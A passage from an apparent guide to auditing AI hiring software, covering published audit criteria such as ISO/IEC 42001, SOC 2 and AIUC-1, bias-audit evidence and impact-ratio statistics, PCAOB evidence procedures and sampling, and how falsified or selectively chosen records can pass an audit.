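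This is plausible, but it fits poorly with their definition of a criterion audit, in which the criteria determine whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. A vendor could comply with Local Law 144 and still fail the audit because it had made nobody accountable for disparate impact. An employer reading the result would need to know whether the vendor had failed a legal requirement or one based on BABL AI's view of good practice. The extra criteria are also hard to sustain commercially, because a vendor that dislikes them can hire an auditor who leaves them out and still satisfy the law. On the other hand, a firm whose clients accept the longer list can bill for more work.

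### What the published sets measure

Several organizations publish sets of audit criteria, so auditors do not always have to derive their own from a law. The title of a set does not always make clear what it measures, so a vendor's certificate may have little to do with the buyer's concern.

| Criteria | What the auditor judges | How they treat an impact ratio of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing AI | No fixed limit, but the company must assess its systems' effects on people |
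| ISO/IEC 42006 | The body that certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001 | Not relevant |
| SOC 2 criteria | Controls over security, availability and related matters | Outside the usual scope |
| AI Controls Matrix | Controls across the AI supply chain, mainly for security | No fixed limit |
| AIUC-1 | The safeguards and behavior of a particular AI agent | Bias is one of the harmful outputs to prevent and test for, with no fixed limit |

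ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how a company sets its AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. An annex lists 38 controls. The company records which ones apply and justifies leaving out the rest, so two companies can be certified to the same standard with different controls.

ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds AI-specific requirements, for instance on auditors' competence, to the general rules for certification bodies. An accreditor can use it to check whether the hiring software vendor's certifier is fit for the job, but the vendor itself cannot be certified under it.

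In a SOC 2 examination, the auditor judges a company's controls largely against commitments the company has made to its customers. The processing integrity category, for example, covers whether a system processes data completely, accurately and as authorized, so software that correctly applies a biased scoring rule could meet that standard.

The AICPA is revising these criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the October draft covers AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, training data management and the risks of automated decisions. These additions are "points of focus," which help an auditor apply a criterion but are not requirements. The AICPA is accepting comments until January 15, 2027. If it adopts the revision, the new version will apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027, though companies may use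 it earlier.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released the AI Controls Matrix in July 2025 with 243 controls in 18 areas. The matrix divides responsibility among the cloud host, the model's developer and the company that builds an application with the model. This is useful if the hiring-software vendor runs another company's model on a third company's servers, because each company might otherwise assume that another is handling a risk.

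### AIUC-1 and the insurance question

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as sending an email or issuing a refund. AIUC revises the standard quarterly. The July 15, 2026 release has 51 requirements in force: 8 on data and privacy, 10 on security, 12 on safety, 4 on reliability, 15 on accountability and 2 on risks to society. Some are optional, and others apply only to agents with certain capabilities.

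AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, filed in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, explains how the requirements work for an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. The company must show that the agent can call only approved tools, that its transactions have limits, and that each call is logged. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. Unlike a policy review, this test produces direct evidence of what the agent does, at least for the attacks the tester tries.

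Outside auditors accredited by AIUC examine the company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first accredited auditor, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that audits are annual and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and therefore advises buyers to ask for the latest test results as well as the certificate.

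AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, and certification is a step toward getting a policy. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that government regulation is hard to get right and that AI companies are already retreating from voluntary commitments. He sees insurance as a third way to align incentives. According to Zeltser, the founders argue that AIUC has a reason to be strict because it would bear losses if certified agents caused harm. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues on similar grounds for requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance.

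Critics reply that one company writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares it with the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. The vendor also chooses its auditor and decides which of its agents to certify. Since AIUC accredits the auditors itself, no outside body oversees them as national accreditors oversee auditors for ISO/IEC 42001.

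The insurance incentive is real, but it doesn't apply to the certificates of vendors that buy no policy from AIUC. AIUC also benefits from a new customer immediately, while claims may take years to arrive. Publishing the tests and their failure rates would reassure buyers more, because outsiders could then check whether AIUC's standards were slipping. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in the filing and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence."

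AIUC-1's partnership with the AICPA may give it more standing. Bramwell reports that the partners describe their combined certification, announced on October 19, 2026, as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The certification is still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The SOC 2 part brings in an established professional body and accounting firms that undergo peer review, but AIUC still writes the AI-specific criteria. The Journal of Accountancy has also reported accountants' warnings that a push for "fast and easy" high-volume SOC work could reduce quality and objectivity.

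### Box-ticking, gaming and gaps

Lam and colleagues describe a trade-off that affects all these sets of criteria. Requirements that are too broad make an audit ineffective, while requirements that are too narrow reduce it to a checklist that auditors can complete without serving the law's purpose.

Vague criteria are common. Under R.C, the vendor must assess risks in a "sufficiently rigorous manner," and a spreadsheet that rates every risk as unlikely and minor might satisfy a lenient auditor. Under AIUC-1's two requirements on societal risk, companies must "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, so a document may be enough. For this reason, Zeltser recommends that buyers look closely at the testing behind the safety and societal requirements. Another AIUC-1 requirement is for outside experts to test for harmful outputs at least every three months,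 but it doesn't specify how many failures are too many.

When a criterion is precise, a company can adjust its product to meet the wording without serving the purpose. Suppose a criterion required an impact ratio of at least 0.8 at the software's default cut-off. The vendor could set the default to 70, where the ratio is exactly 0.8, even if nearly all its customers used 85. The auditor would correctly report that the software met the criterion, though it would be no fairer to applicants.

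Precise thresholds can also create loopholes. Lam and colleagues allow a vendor to exclude any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the sample from the impact ratio calculations, so a vendor with 10,000 applications could exclude a group of 190 people. They limit this loophole by requiring the vendor to justify the exclusion and disclose the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

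Whoever writes a precise criterion also has to choose between disputed definitions of fairness, and the auditor then applies the chosen one. Suppose a job requires a license that 40 of 100 male applicants and 32 of 100 female applicants hold, and the software advances only license holders, three-quarters of them in each group. It then advances 30 men and 24 women, the same impact ratio of 0.8 as before. The software disadvantages women under a definition that compares all applicants, but treats men and women equally under one that compares only equally qualified applicants. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about such definitions and that companies may try to shape standards in their own interest.

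Lam and colleagues concede that companies could also reverse-engineer published criteria to game an audit, but they don't expect this to be an immediate problem. Secret criteria would be worse, because readers could not tell what a pass meant. A compromise for direct testing is to publish the criterion but keep the individual test cases confidential. For example, an AI agent's developer would know that the auditor will try to trigger unauthorized refunds, but not which messages the auditor will send. Document review offers no such protection, because the company designs and runs the tests itself.

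The approach in Q.D seems a sensible compromise for decisions such as the choice of cut-off. The criterion specifies exactly what the vendor must disclose, and the auditor judges whether the vendor's reasons are good. This makes omissions easy to spot and mechanical compliance harder. However, two auditors may disagree, so the approach works only if auditors are competent and have no reason to be lenient.

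Frequent revision can close loopholes as companies find them and helps criteria keep up with new kinds of AI systems, but it also makes certificates harder to compare. An agent certified in January and a competitor certified in August may have met different criteria, so AIUC recommends that assurance records state which version was used.

None of this helps with harms that the criteria leave out. Local Law 144 requires impact ratios only for race or ethnicity and sex. A tool could have perfect ratios on both and still reject nearly everyone over 50, or applicants whose disability affects how they answer a video interview. Q.C requires the vendor to disclose which demographic categories it did not analyze, which at least warns readers of the gap. Lam and colleagues also caution that they wrote their criteria for certain designs of hiring software and that the criteria may not fit others.

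The eight disparate impact criteria do not even cover the quality of the hiring decisions. Software that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1.0 in a large enough sample, and its vendor could document every step of the calculation, but the software would be useless for finding good employees.

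## Gathering evidence and judging its quality

Once the auditor and the vendor have agreed on scope and criteria, the auditor needs evidence of whether the vendor meets the criteria. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City lets auditors decide how to access a hiring tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some auditors fill this gap with AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence. For example, BABL AI cites it in a report that HackerRank (2024) published on its software for detecting plagiarism in coding tests.

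Lam and colleagues divide the audit into stages. After scoping, the vendor submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor reads it, asks for more documents or interviews where there are gaps, and forms a preliminary view. During verification, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true before reaching a final opinion. A criterion can therefore pass the preliminary review but fail verification. The stages overlap in practice, because a submission may already include the logs or database queries that an auditor would use for verification.

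The hiring software vendor from the earlier example submits a file with one row for each of 2,000 applicants, giving the applicant's sex, the software's score and whether the software advanced them. It also submits the code that produced its results table, and a log of the year's 14 releases with a manager's approval for each. The auditor will test the claims that the impact ratio for women is 0.73 and that a named manager approved every release beforehand.

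### From the file to the impact ratio

According to the file, the software advanced 300 of 1,000 men and 220 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 30 and 22 percent, so the impact ratio is 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73. For a sample this large, the significance test that Lam and colleagues require is a z-test, which compares the gap between the two rates with the variation that chance alone would produce. The overall selection rate is 520 of 2,000, or 26 percent, which gives:

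z = (0.30 − 0.22) / √(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 4.1

If the software really advanced men and women at the same rate, a gap this large would appear by chance about five times in 100,000. New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has set no requirement for statistical significance, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

The vendor must also report a margin of error. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.63 to 0.85. There is little doubt that the software advances women less often, but the true ratio could be on either side of 0.8. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.73, but z would drop to 1.3, and chance could easily explain the difference in rates.

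An auditor can redo these sums in minutes, but evaluating the decisions behind them is harder. Four of those decisions could have changed the ratio, as follows.

| Decision | An alternative and the ratio it would give | What the auditor asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Count everyone who scores above the median: 550 men and 450 women, ratio 0.82 | Reasons for the definition, and how customers use the scores |
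| Threshold | Raise the cut-off from 70 to 80 points: 140 men and 90 women, ratio 0.64 | The settings in the test, the default, and the range customers can choose |
| Dataset | Use one customer's applicants: 150 of 400 men and 120 of 600 women, ratio 0.53 | The source and dates of the data, and reasons for leaving any out |
| Demographics | Guess sex from first names, with one guess in five wrong: 284 "men" and 236 "women," ratio 0.83 | The method, its error rate, and the effect of errors on the ratio |

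The dataset matters because vendors often pool data from several customers. If one customer's ratio is 0.53, the vendor's other customers must account for the remaining 150 of 600 men and 100 of 400 women, a ratio of 1.0, so the pooled figure of 0.73 describes neither that customer nor the others. DCWP lets an employer rely on pooled data if the employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time, even if the contributors were hiring for different types of jobs. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analyzed 116 bias audits published under the New York law and often could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into the audit on its website.

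Demographic data are often missing altogether. Most vendors come to BABL AI with little or none, according to *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* (Brown, 2026). They can then try to infer the data or find test data elsewhere. HackerRank, for instance, used open-source software to estimate applicants' sex and race from their names. City officials had indicated that they might accept such estimates in test data, despite their published ban on them.

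Random errors in such guesses tend to make the tool look fairer than it is. Men mislabeled as women tend to raise the apparent rate for women, and women mislabeled as men tend to lower the apparent rate for men, so the impact ratio moves toward 1.0. Lam and colleagues therefore require vendors to carry the inference errors through to the impact ratio.

Even when applicants are asked to state their own sex and race, some leave the question blank. Suppose the file also listed 200 people of unknown sex, 50 of whom the software advanced. If those 50 were all men and the other 150 all women, the true ratio would be 0.57. In the opposite case it would be 0.99. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of the audits lacked race or sex information for some applicants. They calculated that 70 percent of the published ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to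 the group in question. That assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

Under AS 1105, the auditor must obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" as a reasonable basis for the opinion. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more evidence when a claim is more likely to be wrong, and less corroboration when the evidence is better. Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, meaning its relevance to the claim and its reliability. Evidence also includes information that contradicts the company's claims.

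The PCAOB adds that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Suppose the vendor supports its ratio with the results table, a slide presentation, a dashboard screenshot and statements from three engineers, all derived from the same file. If the export program dropped November's rejected applicants, all six pieces of evidence are wrong in the same way. A count of November's applications from a customer's own system would add much more than a seventh piece derived from that file.

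The relevance of evidence depends on what a procedure tests, when the auditor performs it, and how detailed the information is. Some of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection fail on the first of these because the applicants' scores in their test data came from a random-number function rather than from the hiring tool. Collecting more of these scores would not make them relevant to how the tool treats applicants.

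Even real data can be out of date. HackerRank's test data ended in February 2023, about 17 months before BABL AI signed its opinion in July 2024. The data could support a conclusion about the software as it was when HackerRank collected them, but an employer in 2024 would also need to know what had changed since. Data can also lack the necessary detail. For example, an auditor couldn't check the ratio for Black women using a file with only the totals for men and women.

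For reliability, the PCAOB gives four general comparisons:

- **Outside and inside sources.** Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. A customer's count of its applicants is better than the vendor's.
- **Strong and weak controls.** Company information is more reliable if the company has effective controls over it. A log that engineers cannot edit is better than a shared spreadsheet.
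- **Direct and indirect evidence.** Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. A ratio that the auditor calculates from the file is better than the vendor's results table.
- **Originals and copies.** An original document is more reliable than a copy or a conversion. The database is better than a screenshot of it.

These comparisons can conflict. A customer is an outside source, but a count it took from the vendor's dashboard is still the vendor's number. An auditor who calculates the ratio gets the result directly but still depends on the vendor's file. The comparison between originals and copies is less helpful for AI systems, whose records are almost all electronic. Someone with the right access can edit an original log, so it matters more who has that access and whether the system keeps a history of changes. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related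 to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) accordingly put more emphasis on controls over information technology.

The preference for direct evidence is also a reason to prefer direct testing to document review. Brown, who helped argue for document review in 2024, now calls testing by the auditor "the more thorough path."

Paragraph .10 of AS 1105 requires an auditor who uses information the company produced to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. The auditor must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. These requirements matter even more in a document-based AI audit than in a financial one, because the company produced almost all the evidence.

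Accuracy and completeness require tests in opposite directions. To test accuracy, the auditor picks rows from the vendor's file and looks up each applicant in the software's log to see whether the score and outcome match. This cannot reveal an applicant who is missing from the file, because the auditor can pick only rows that exist. To test completeness, the auditor must start from the log and look for each applicant in the file. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard, gives a similar example from accounting: an auditor looking for unrecorded sales should start from shipping documents, not the list of recorded sales.

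The vendor also controls the log, so the auditor would do better to start from a customer's records. If those records come through the vendor, the auditor should check that the vendor has not changed them.

Alternatively, the auditor can test the vendor's controls. The vendor might have a program that every night compares the number of rows in the file with the number of applicants in the log and alerts an engineer if they differ. The auditor would need evidence that the program ran throughout the period and that someone acted on its alerts.

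Brown advises vendors to do their best with the data they have and to document their reasons, because regulators and clients respond well to good-faith efforts. This is sensible advice for vendors, but a good explanation of why data are missing does not replace the data for an auditor, and the evidence may still be insufficient for a positive opinion.

### Seven procedures

AS 1105 describes seven procedures for obtaining evidence. An auditor may use the same procedure for different purposes. For example, reading the manager's approvals tests a control, while reading applicants' records tests the numbers. If one procedure is meant to serve two purposes, it has to achieve both.

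The most common procedure in a document review is inspection, the examination of records or physical assets. An AI auditor inspects policies, test reports, code, settings and logs. To check the approval rule, the auditor compares the date of each of the 14 approvals with the release date, and might find that two approvals came a day late. Inspection is cheap and can cover a full year of events. But a signature does not show that the manager read anything before signing. Code in a repository shows what a program would do, but not that the vendor used that program to make the results table. The PCAOB also does not expect auditors to be experts at detecting forged documents.

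Observation means watching someone else perform a procedure. Lam and colleagues suggest that an employee could repeat the bias calculation in an interview while the auditor watches. They call this observing a "re-performance," but under the PCAOB's definitions it counts only as observation, because the vendor's employee does the work. Watching the calculation could reveal that the code does not produce the reported results table. But observation provides evidence only about that moment, and people may behave differently in front of an auditor. A manager who usually approves releases without reading the test results may read them carefully while the auditor is there.

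In an inquiry, the auditor questions knowledgeable people inside or outside the company. This is often the quickest way to learn which records exist and what they leave out. For example, an engineer might mention that a data file excludes applicants who withdrew, which isn't clear from the column headings. Lam and colleagues also use interviews to check whether the people who wrote a risk assessment can explain and justify it.

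The PCAOB states that questioning company staff is never enough by itself to conclude that a control works, because people can be mistaken, poorly informed or reluctant to embarrass their employer. If a manager says she approves every release, the auditor still has to look at the approvals. HackerRank's evidence for its risk assessment included a spreadsheet, notes and the participants' oral testimony. This is better than testimony alone, but all of it came from the company.

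A confirmation is a written answer that an outside party sends directly to the auditor. Financial auditors use confirmations to check what a company's customers owe it. An AI auditor could ask the vendor's customers how many applicants the software scored in March, or ask a cloud host which version of the model was running. Because the answer does not pass through the vendor, it may be the best evidence the auditor can get without testing the software. But customers may not keep such counts, and they have little reason to spend time answering an auditor. BABL AI's letter to HackerRank lists inspection, interviews, observation and inquiry "amongst others," but does not mention confirmation.

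Recalculation is a check of the arithmetic. Gerchick and colleagues found published audits in which a group's selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. HackerRank's web page has a similar error. It gives a selection rate of 0.762 for Black applicants and 0.860 for Hispanic or Latino applicants, the group with the highest rate, but reports an impact ratio of 0.866 instead of 0.886. The mistake makes the product look slightly worse and is probably a typing error, but a simple spreadsheet check would have caught it. Recalculation does not test the inputs, so the hiring vendor's 0.73 would pass even if the 300 and 220 used to calculate it were false.

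In reperformance, the auditor independently repeats a procedure or control that company staff carried out. For the hiring software, the auditor could run the audited version on the 2,000 original applications and compare the new scores with those in the file. A match would show that the scores came from this software, which neither inspection nor recalculation can establish. The auditor can also reperform a control, for instance by checking a release against the manager's list of requirements to see whether she should have approved it.

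Reperformance is harder with AI systems than in accounting. The vendor may have deleted the old version, or the software may depend on another company's model that has since changed. Some systems also give different answers to the same input. An applicant who scores 71 in one run and 68 in the next passes a cut-off of 70 only the first time, though both scores may be genuine. The auditor should therefore decide before the rerun how much disagreement to accept, perhaps by first running the software several times on the same applications to measure its normal variation. Even a perfect match provides no evidence about applications that the vendor left out.

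Finally, auditors use analytical procedures to check whether numbers are plausible given other numbers. Accountants might compare a hotel's revenue with its number of rooms. An AI auditor can compare the number of applicants in the file with the number the vendor billed its customers for, or ask why one month has half as many rejections as the others. Some of the results that Gerchick and colleagues collected should have prompted questions. One set of test data produced the same selection rate for every group. In 54 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most-selected group, as the law requires. Most of these cases came from different interpretations of which groups were eligible for the comparison.

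Simple cross-checks reveal discrepancies in the figures on HackerRank's page. Men, women and applicants of unknown sex add up to 5,967, but the equivalent total by race is 6,234. One table lists 1,070 Black applicants, while another lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women, or 1,614 in all. These may be errors made in copying the report to the web, so they do not prove that the original test was wrong or that BABL AI overlooked a problem. An auditor should still resolve such discrepancies before relying on a table.

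Analytical procedures can show that something is odd but rarely why, and they will miss wrong numbers that look plausible. The procedures work best when the auditor has a well-founded expectation to compare the results with. Accountants who have audited many similar hotels know roughly what revenue to expect from a hundred rooms. AI auditors have far less experience of what impact ratio or failure rate is normal for a given type of system.

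### Which records to check, and how many

An auditor can test every item, select specific items, or take a sample. The PCAOB suggests testing everything when there are only a few large items, when the risk is high and other methods would not provide enough evidence, or when software can do the work. The 14 releases are few enough to check individually. If two of them lacked prior approval and the auditor checked only four chosen at random, the auditor would have a 49 percent chance of missing both.

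Selecting specific items is useful when the auditor knows where errors are most likely or would matter most. In the hiring file, the auditor might check every applicant who scored between 68 and 72, since a small error there could reverse the outcome. But the result applies only to those applicants, so if 3 of 100 such records are wrong, the auditor cannot infer that 3 percent of the whole file is wrong.

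For a conclusion about the whole file, the auditor needs a representative sample, and basic probability gives the minimum size. Suppose a fraction p of the records is wrong. A randomly chosen record is correct with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the auditor wants to be confident at level C that the error rate is below p, this probability must be no higher than 1 − C. Solving for n gives:

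n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 5 percent, an auditor needs a random sample of 59 records with no errors, since n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4. If 5 percent or more of the records in the file were wrong, fewer than one in twenty such samples would contain no errors. Similarly, the PCAOB allows an auditor who finds no failures in 60 items to conclude that the risk of a failure rate above 5 percent is acceptably low.

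Some auditors use tables with slightly higher minimum sample sizes. *Attribute Sampling* (2011), a guide from the inspector general of the US housing department (HUD OIG), gives minimums for lists of more than 200 items.

| Confidence | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean records needed by the formula | HUD OIG's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 22 | 25 |
| 90% | 5% | 45 | 50 |
| 95% | 10% | 29 | 35 |
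| 95% | 5% | 59 | 65 |
| 95% | 1% | 299 | none given |

The size of the list hardly matters unless it is short, so 59 records would also be enough for a file of two million applicants. An acceptable error rate of 5 percent is common for testing controls, but it is too lenient for the hiring file. Suppose a bug had marked 80 women as rejected when the software had advanced them. The software would then have advanced 300 of 1,000 women, and the gap between men and women would disappear. Yet only 4 percent of the file would be wrong, and a sample of 59 would have about a 9 percent chance of missing all 80 errors.

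The auditor should therefore work backward from the conclusion to decide how many records to check. If 20 records, 1 percent of the file, had errors of this kind, the ratio would rise from 0.73 to 0.80. To rule that out with 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs to check about 300 records and find no errors. It may be easier to have a program compare all 2,000 rows with the log. The PCAOB found that auditors of financial statements increasingly analyze whole sets of transactions this way. Checking every row removes the risk of an unlucky sample, but the auditor can still use an unsuitable test or fail to recognize an error.

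The formula assumes that the auditor finds no errors. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from an AICPA guide, shows how much one error changes the result. If all 150 items in a sample pass, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 2.0 percent. If one fails, that limit rises to 3.2 percent. The auditor should also find out what caused the error, since a typing mistake may be isolated while a bug in the export program probably affected other records. If the vendor cannot produce the log entry for a sampled record, the auditor should normally count it as a failure, because otherwise the vendor could improve its result by not producing the worst records.

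These calculations require a random sample from a complete and genuine list. If the vendor chooses the 59 records, it may choose ones it knows to be correct. If the vendor has deleted the records of 100 rejected women from the file, no sample from the file can include them. HUD OIG therefore tells auditors to check that a list is complete before they sample from it, for instance by reconciling it with other records. If the vendor has altered the file and the log consistently, every sampled record will match, and the calculation will give 95 percent confidence in a false result.

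BABL AI's letter to HackerRank mentions inspection of "select samples" of the test data but does not give their size or explain how the auditor chose them. Without that information, readers cannot work out what error rate the samples could have ruled out.

### Audit risk

How confident the auditor needs to be in one test depends partly on the other evidence. Auditors think about this in terms of audit risk, the risk of giving a favorable opinion on something that is materially wrong. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* breaks it down into three components:

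- **Inherent risk:** how prone a claim is to material error before one considers any controls. It is high for the impact ratio if the vendor has to combine data from several customers in different formats.
- **Control risk:** the risk that the company's controls will not prevent or catch the error in time. The vendor may, for example, have a second engineer who reviews the calculation.
- **Detection risk:** the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss the error.

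The auditor can assess the first two but cannot change them, since they depend on the company. Only detection risk is under the auditor's control, through the choice, timing and extent of procedures. A common way to express the relationship is:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 percent and sets inherent risk at the maximum, 100 percent. If the auditor has not tested the second engineer's review, control risk is also 100 percent, so detection risk can be no higher than 5 percent. With an acceptable error rate of 5 percent, the auditor then needs 59 clean records. If testing shows that the review catches about half of material errors, control risk is 50 percent. Detection risk can then be 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.5) = 10 percent, and 45 clean records are enough.

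An appendix to AS 2315 extends the formula by splitting detection risk between analytical procedures and detailed tests. In its example, control risk is 50 percent and the analytical procedures have a 30 percent risk of missing an error. The detailed test may then have a risk of missing an error of 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33 percent, which would reduce the sample to 22 records. So an auditor who trusts the vendor's controls and finds the totals plausible can justify checking less than half as many records.

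The PCAOB presents the formula as a planning aid that some auditors find useful, and warns that it does not include every factor. Its inputs are judgments, because nobody can measure whether an engineer's review catches 50 or 70 percent of errors, especially at a young company with few known errors. An auditor under pressure to cut costs could choose whatever control risk makes the sample small enough. It is safer to use the formula to see which assumptions matter most, and to assume that an untested control catches no errors.

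Multiplying the risks also assumes that they are independent. In a document-based AI audit they often are not, because the vendor's reviewer and the auditor may both work from the same file. Suppose the reviewer misses half of all errors and the auditor misses a tenth. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss an error 5 percent of the time. But if the export program left rejected applicants out of the file, and neither person compares it with another source, both will miss the omission every time.

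## How false records pass an audit

A faulty export program can omit rejected applicants' records, or an employee can delete them deliberately. In the hiring software vendor's genuine file, the software advanced 300 of 1,000 men and 220 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.73. If someone deletes the records of 100 rejected women before the vendor submits the file, the women's selection rate rises to 220 / 900 = 24.4 percent, and the impact ratio rises to 0.244 / 0.30 = 0.81.

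The ratio is now above 0.8, so the vendor no longer has to explain it under the criteria of Lam and colleagues. The gap between men and women is still statistically significant, because z falls only from 4.1 to 2.7. To get z below the usual cut-off of 1.96, the employee would have to delete the records of 151 women, which would also raise the ratio to 0.86.

An auditor who recalculates the file will find no error, and will get the same scores by rerunning the software on the 1,900 remaining applications. Every row in the file also matches the software's log, because all of those rows are genuine.

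The employee could also have reached 0.8 by inventing women who advanced or by changing rejections into successes. These methods need fewer changes, but the table shows that an auditor who compares 59 random rows of the file with an unaltered log is more likely to catch them.

| What the employee does | Changes needed for a ratio of 0.8 | Chance that the auditor's sample misses them all |
|---|---|---|
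| Deletes rejected women | 84 | 100% |
| Invents women who advanced | 27 | 45% |
| Changes women's outcomes from rejected to advanced | 20 | 55% |

An auditor who samples 59 log entries and looks for them in the file has about an 8 percent chance of missing all 84 deletions, provided the employee has not altered the log.

### Types of false record

Records can mislead an auditor in at least seven ways, and each can get past a procedure that auditors routinely use.

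| Type | Example | What misses it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Minutes of a committee meeting that never took place | Inspection, because the minutes contain everything the criterion requires |
| Alteration | Someone changes 20 women's outcomes in both the file and the log | Comparing the file with the log, because both contain the same false outcomes |
| Omission | The file lacks 100 rejected women | Recalculation, and any sample that the auditor draws from the file |
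| Backdating | A manager approves a release in April and dates the approval in March | Comparing approval dates with release dates, because the false date comes first |
| Selective testing | The vendor runs five bias tests and submits the best one | Reperformance, because repeating the submitted test gives the same result |
| Wrong version | The vendor tests version 12, but customers use version 14 | Reperformance, if the vendor also gives the auditor version 12 |
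| Collusion | The auditor signs without testing, or a friendly customer confirms a false number | Confirmation, if the outside party is involved; every procedure, if the auditor is |

A vendor can also mislead an auditor without falsifying any record, by running several tests and submitting only the most favorable result. Suppose the vendor uses test data and draws 1,000 men and 1,000 women at random for each test. If the true impact ratio is 0.73, the measured ratio will be 0.8 or higher by chance in about 13 percent of tests. A vendor that runs five tests on fresh samples therefore has about a 50 percent chance (1 − 0.87⁵) of getting at least one such result. Everything it submits about that test would be true. To detect the selection, the auditor would have to know about the other four tests, but the vendor also keeps the list of tests.

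Some false records are produced without dishonesty. An engineer may export results from the wrong version, or leave out a failed test believing that a bug had spoiled it. Accountants separate fraud from error by intent, but the auditor usually sees only the record, which looks the same in both cases. Once the auditor has found a problem, deliberate deletion is a reason to doubt everything else the same people supplied, while a mistake in one export gives little reason to doubt other records, such as the committee's minutes.

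### What auditors owe

Auditors do not promise to catch forgeries. Paragraph .09 of the PCAOB's AS 1105 states that they need not be experts in authenticating documents. But if they see signs that a document may not be genuine, or that someone has changed its terms without telling them, the PCAOB expects them to change the planned procedures or add new ones, and to consider what the problem means for the rest of the audit. Similarly, ISAE 3000 allows an auditor to accept documents as genuine unless there is a reason to doubt them or the engagement is about whether they are genuine.

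An auditor might suspect that minutes are false if they are dated January but the file was created in May, or if they mention a product name that the company adopted only later. In a document review, however, the vendor decides what the auditor sees. Exporting all records to PDF the day before the audit is innocent in itself, but it gives every file the same creation date and so removes one of these signs. A duty to investigate that begins only when the auditor suspects something therefore protects readers mainly against careless forgers.

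Under paragraph .29, if evidence from one source is inconsistent with evidence from another, or the auditor doubts that some information is reliable, the auditor should do whatever is necessary to resolve the matter. Suppose the altered file lists 1,900 applicants, but a slide in the vendor's presentation gives 2,000. An engineer says the other 100 were test accounts. The auditor needs to see those 100 records rather than take the engineer's word. If they belong to real women whom the software rejected, the auditor also needs to re-examine the release approvals and the risk assessment.

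A newer paragraph, .10A, deals with electronic information that a company received from outside and then passed on to its auditor. One example is a spreadsheet of applicant numbers that a customer emailed to the hiring vendor. The auditor should find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor should then test either whether the company changed the information or the controls that would have prevented changes. The PCAOB's staff published examples of these procedures in October 2025.

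An honest specialist hired by the company can also produce a convincing but wrong report from false data. If the vendor gave its altered data to a respected statistician, the statistician would correctly calculate a ratio of 0.81. When a company's specialist does work that supports its financial statements, the PCAOB requires the auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of the company data the specialist used, and to assess whether the company could influence the specialist's judgment. An AI auditor can sensibly apply both checks to a commissioned bias test or red-team report.

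These rules rest on what accountants call professional skepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind, watching for signs of misstatement and assessing the evidence critically. Skeptical auditors do not assume that managers are dishonest, but they do not take honesty for granted even if last year's audit went well. A standard can easily require skepticism, but auditors find it hard to practice when the client chooses and pays them.

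Near the end of an audit, the auditor asks managers for written representations, such as a statement that they have supplied all the relevant information they know of. For UK audits of financial statements, the ICAEW explains that the managers who sign must have the right responsibilities and knowledge, and must sign as close as practicable to the date of the auditor's report but not after it.

The letter has some value as evidence. A manager who was vague in an interview may hesitate to sign a specific false statement, and a refusal to sign is itself a warning. The letter also protects the auditor. The ICAEW describes negligence cases in which auditors based their defence on something directors had told them but the letter did not include. However, whoever ordered the deletion of 100 women from the file would presumably sign the letter too, and the ICAEW warns auditors never to rely on it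 as a substitute for other work.

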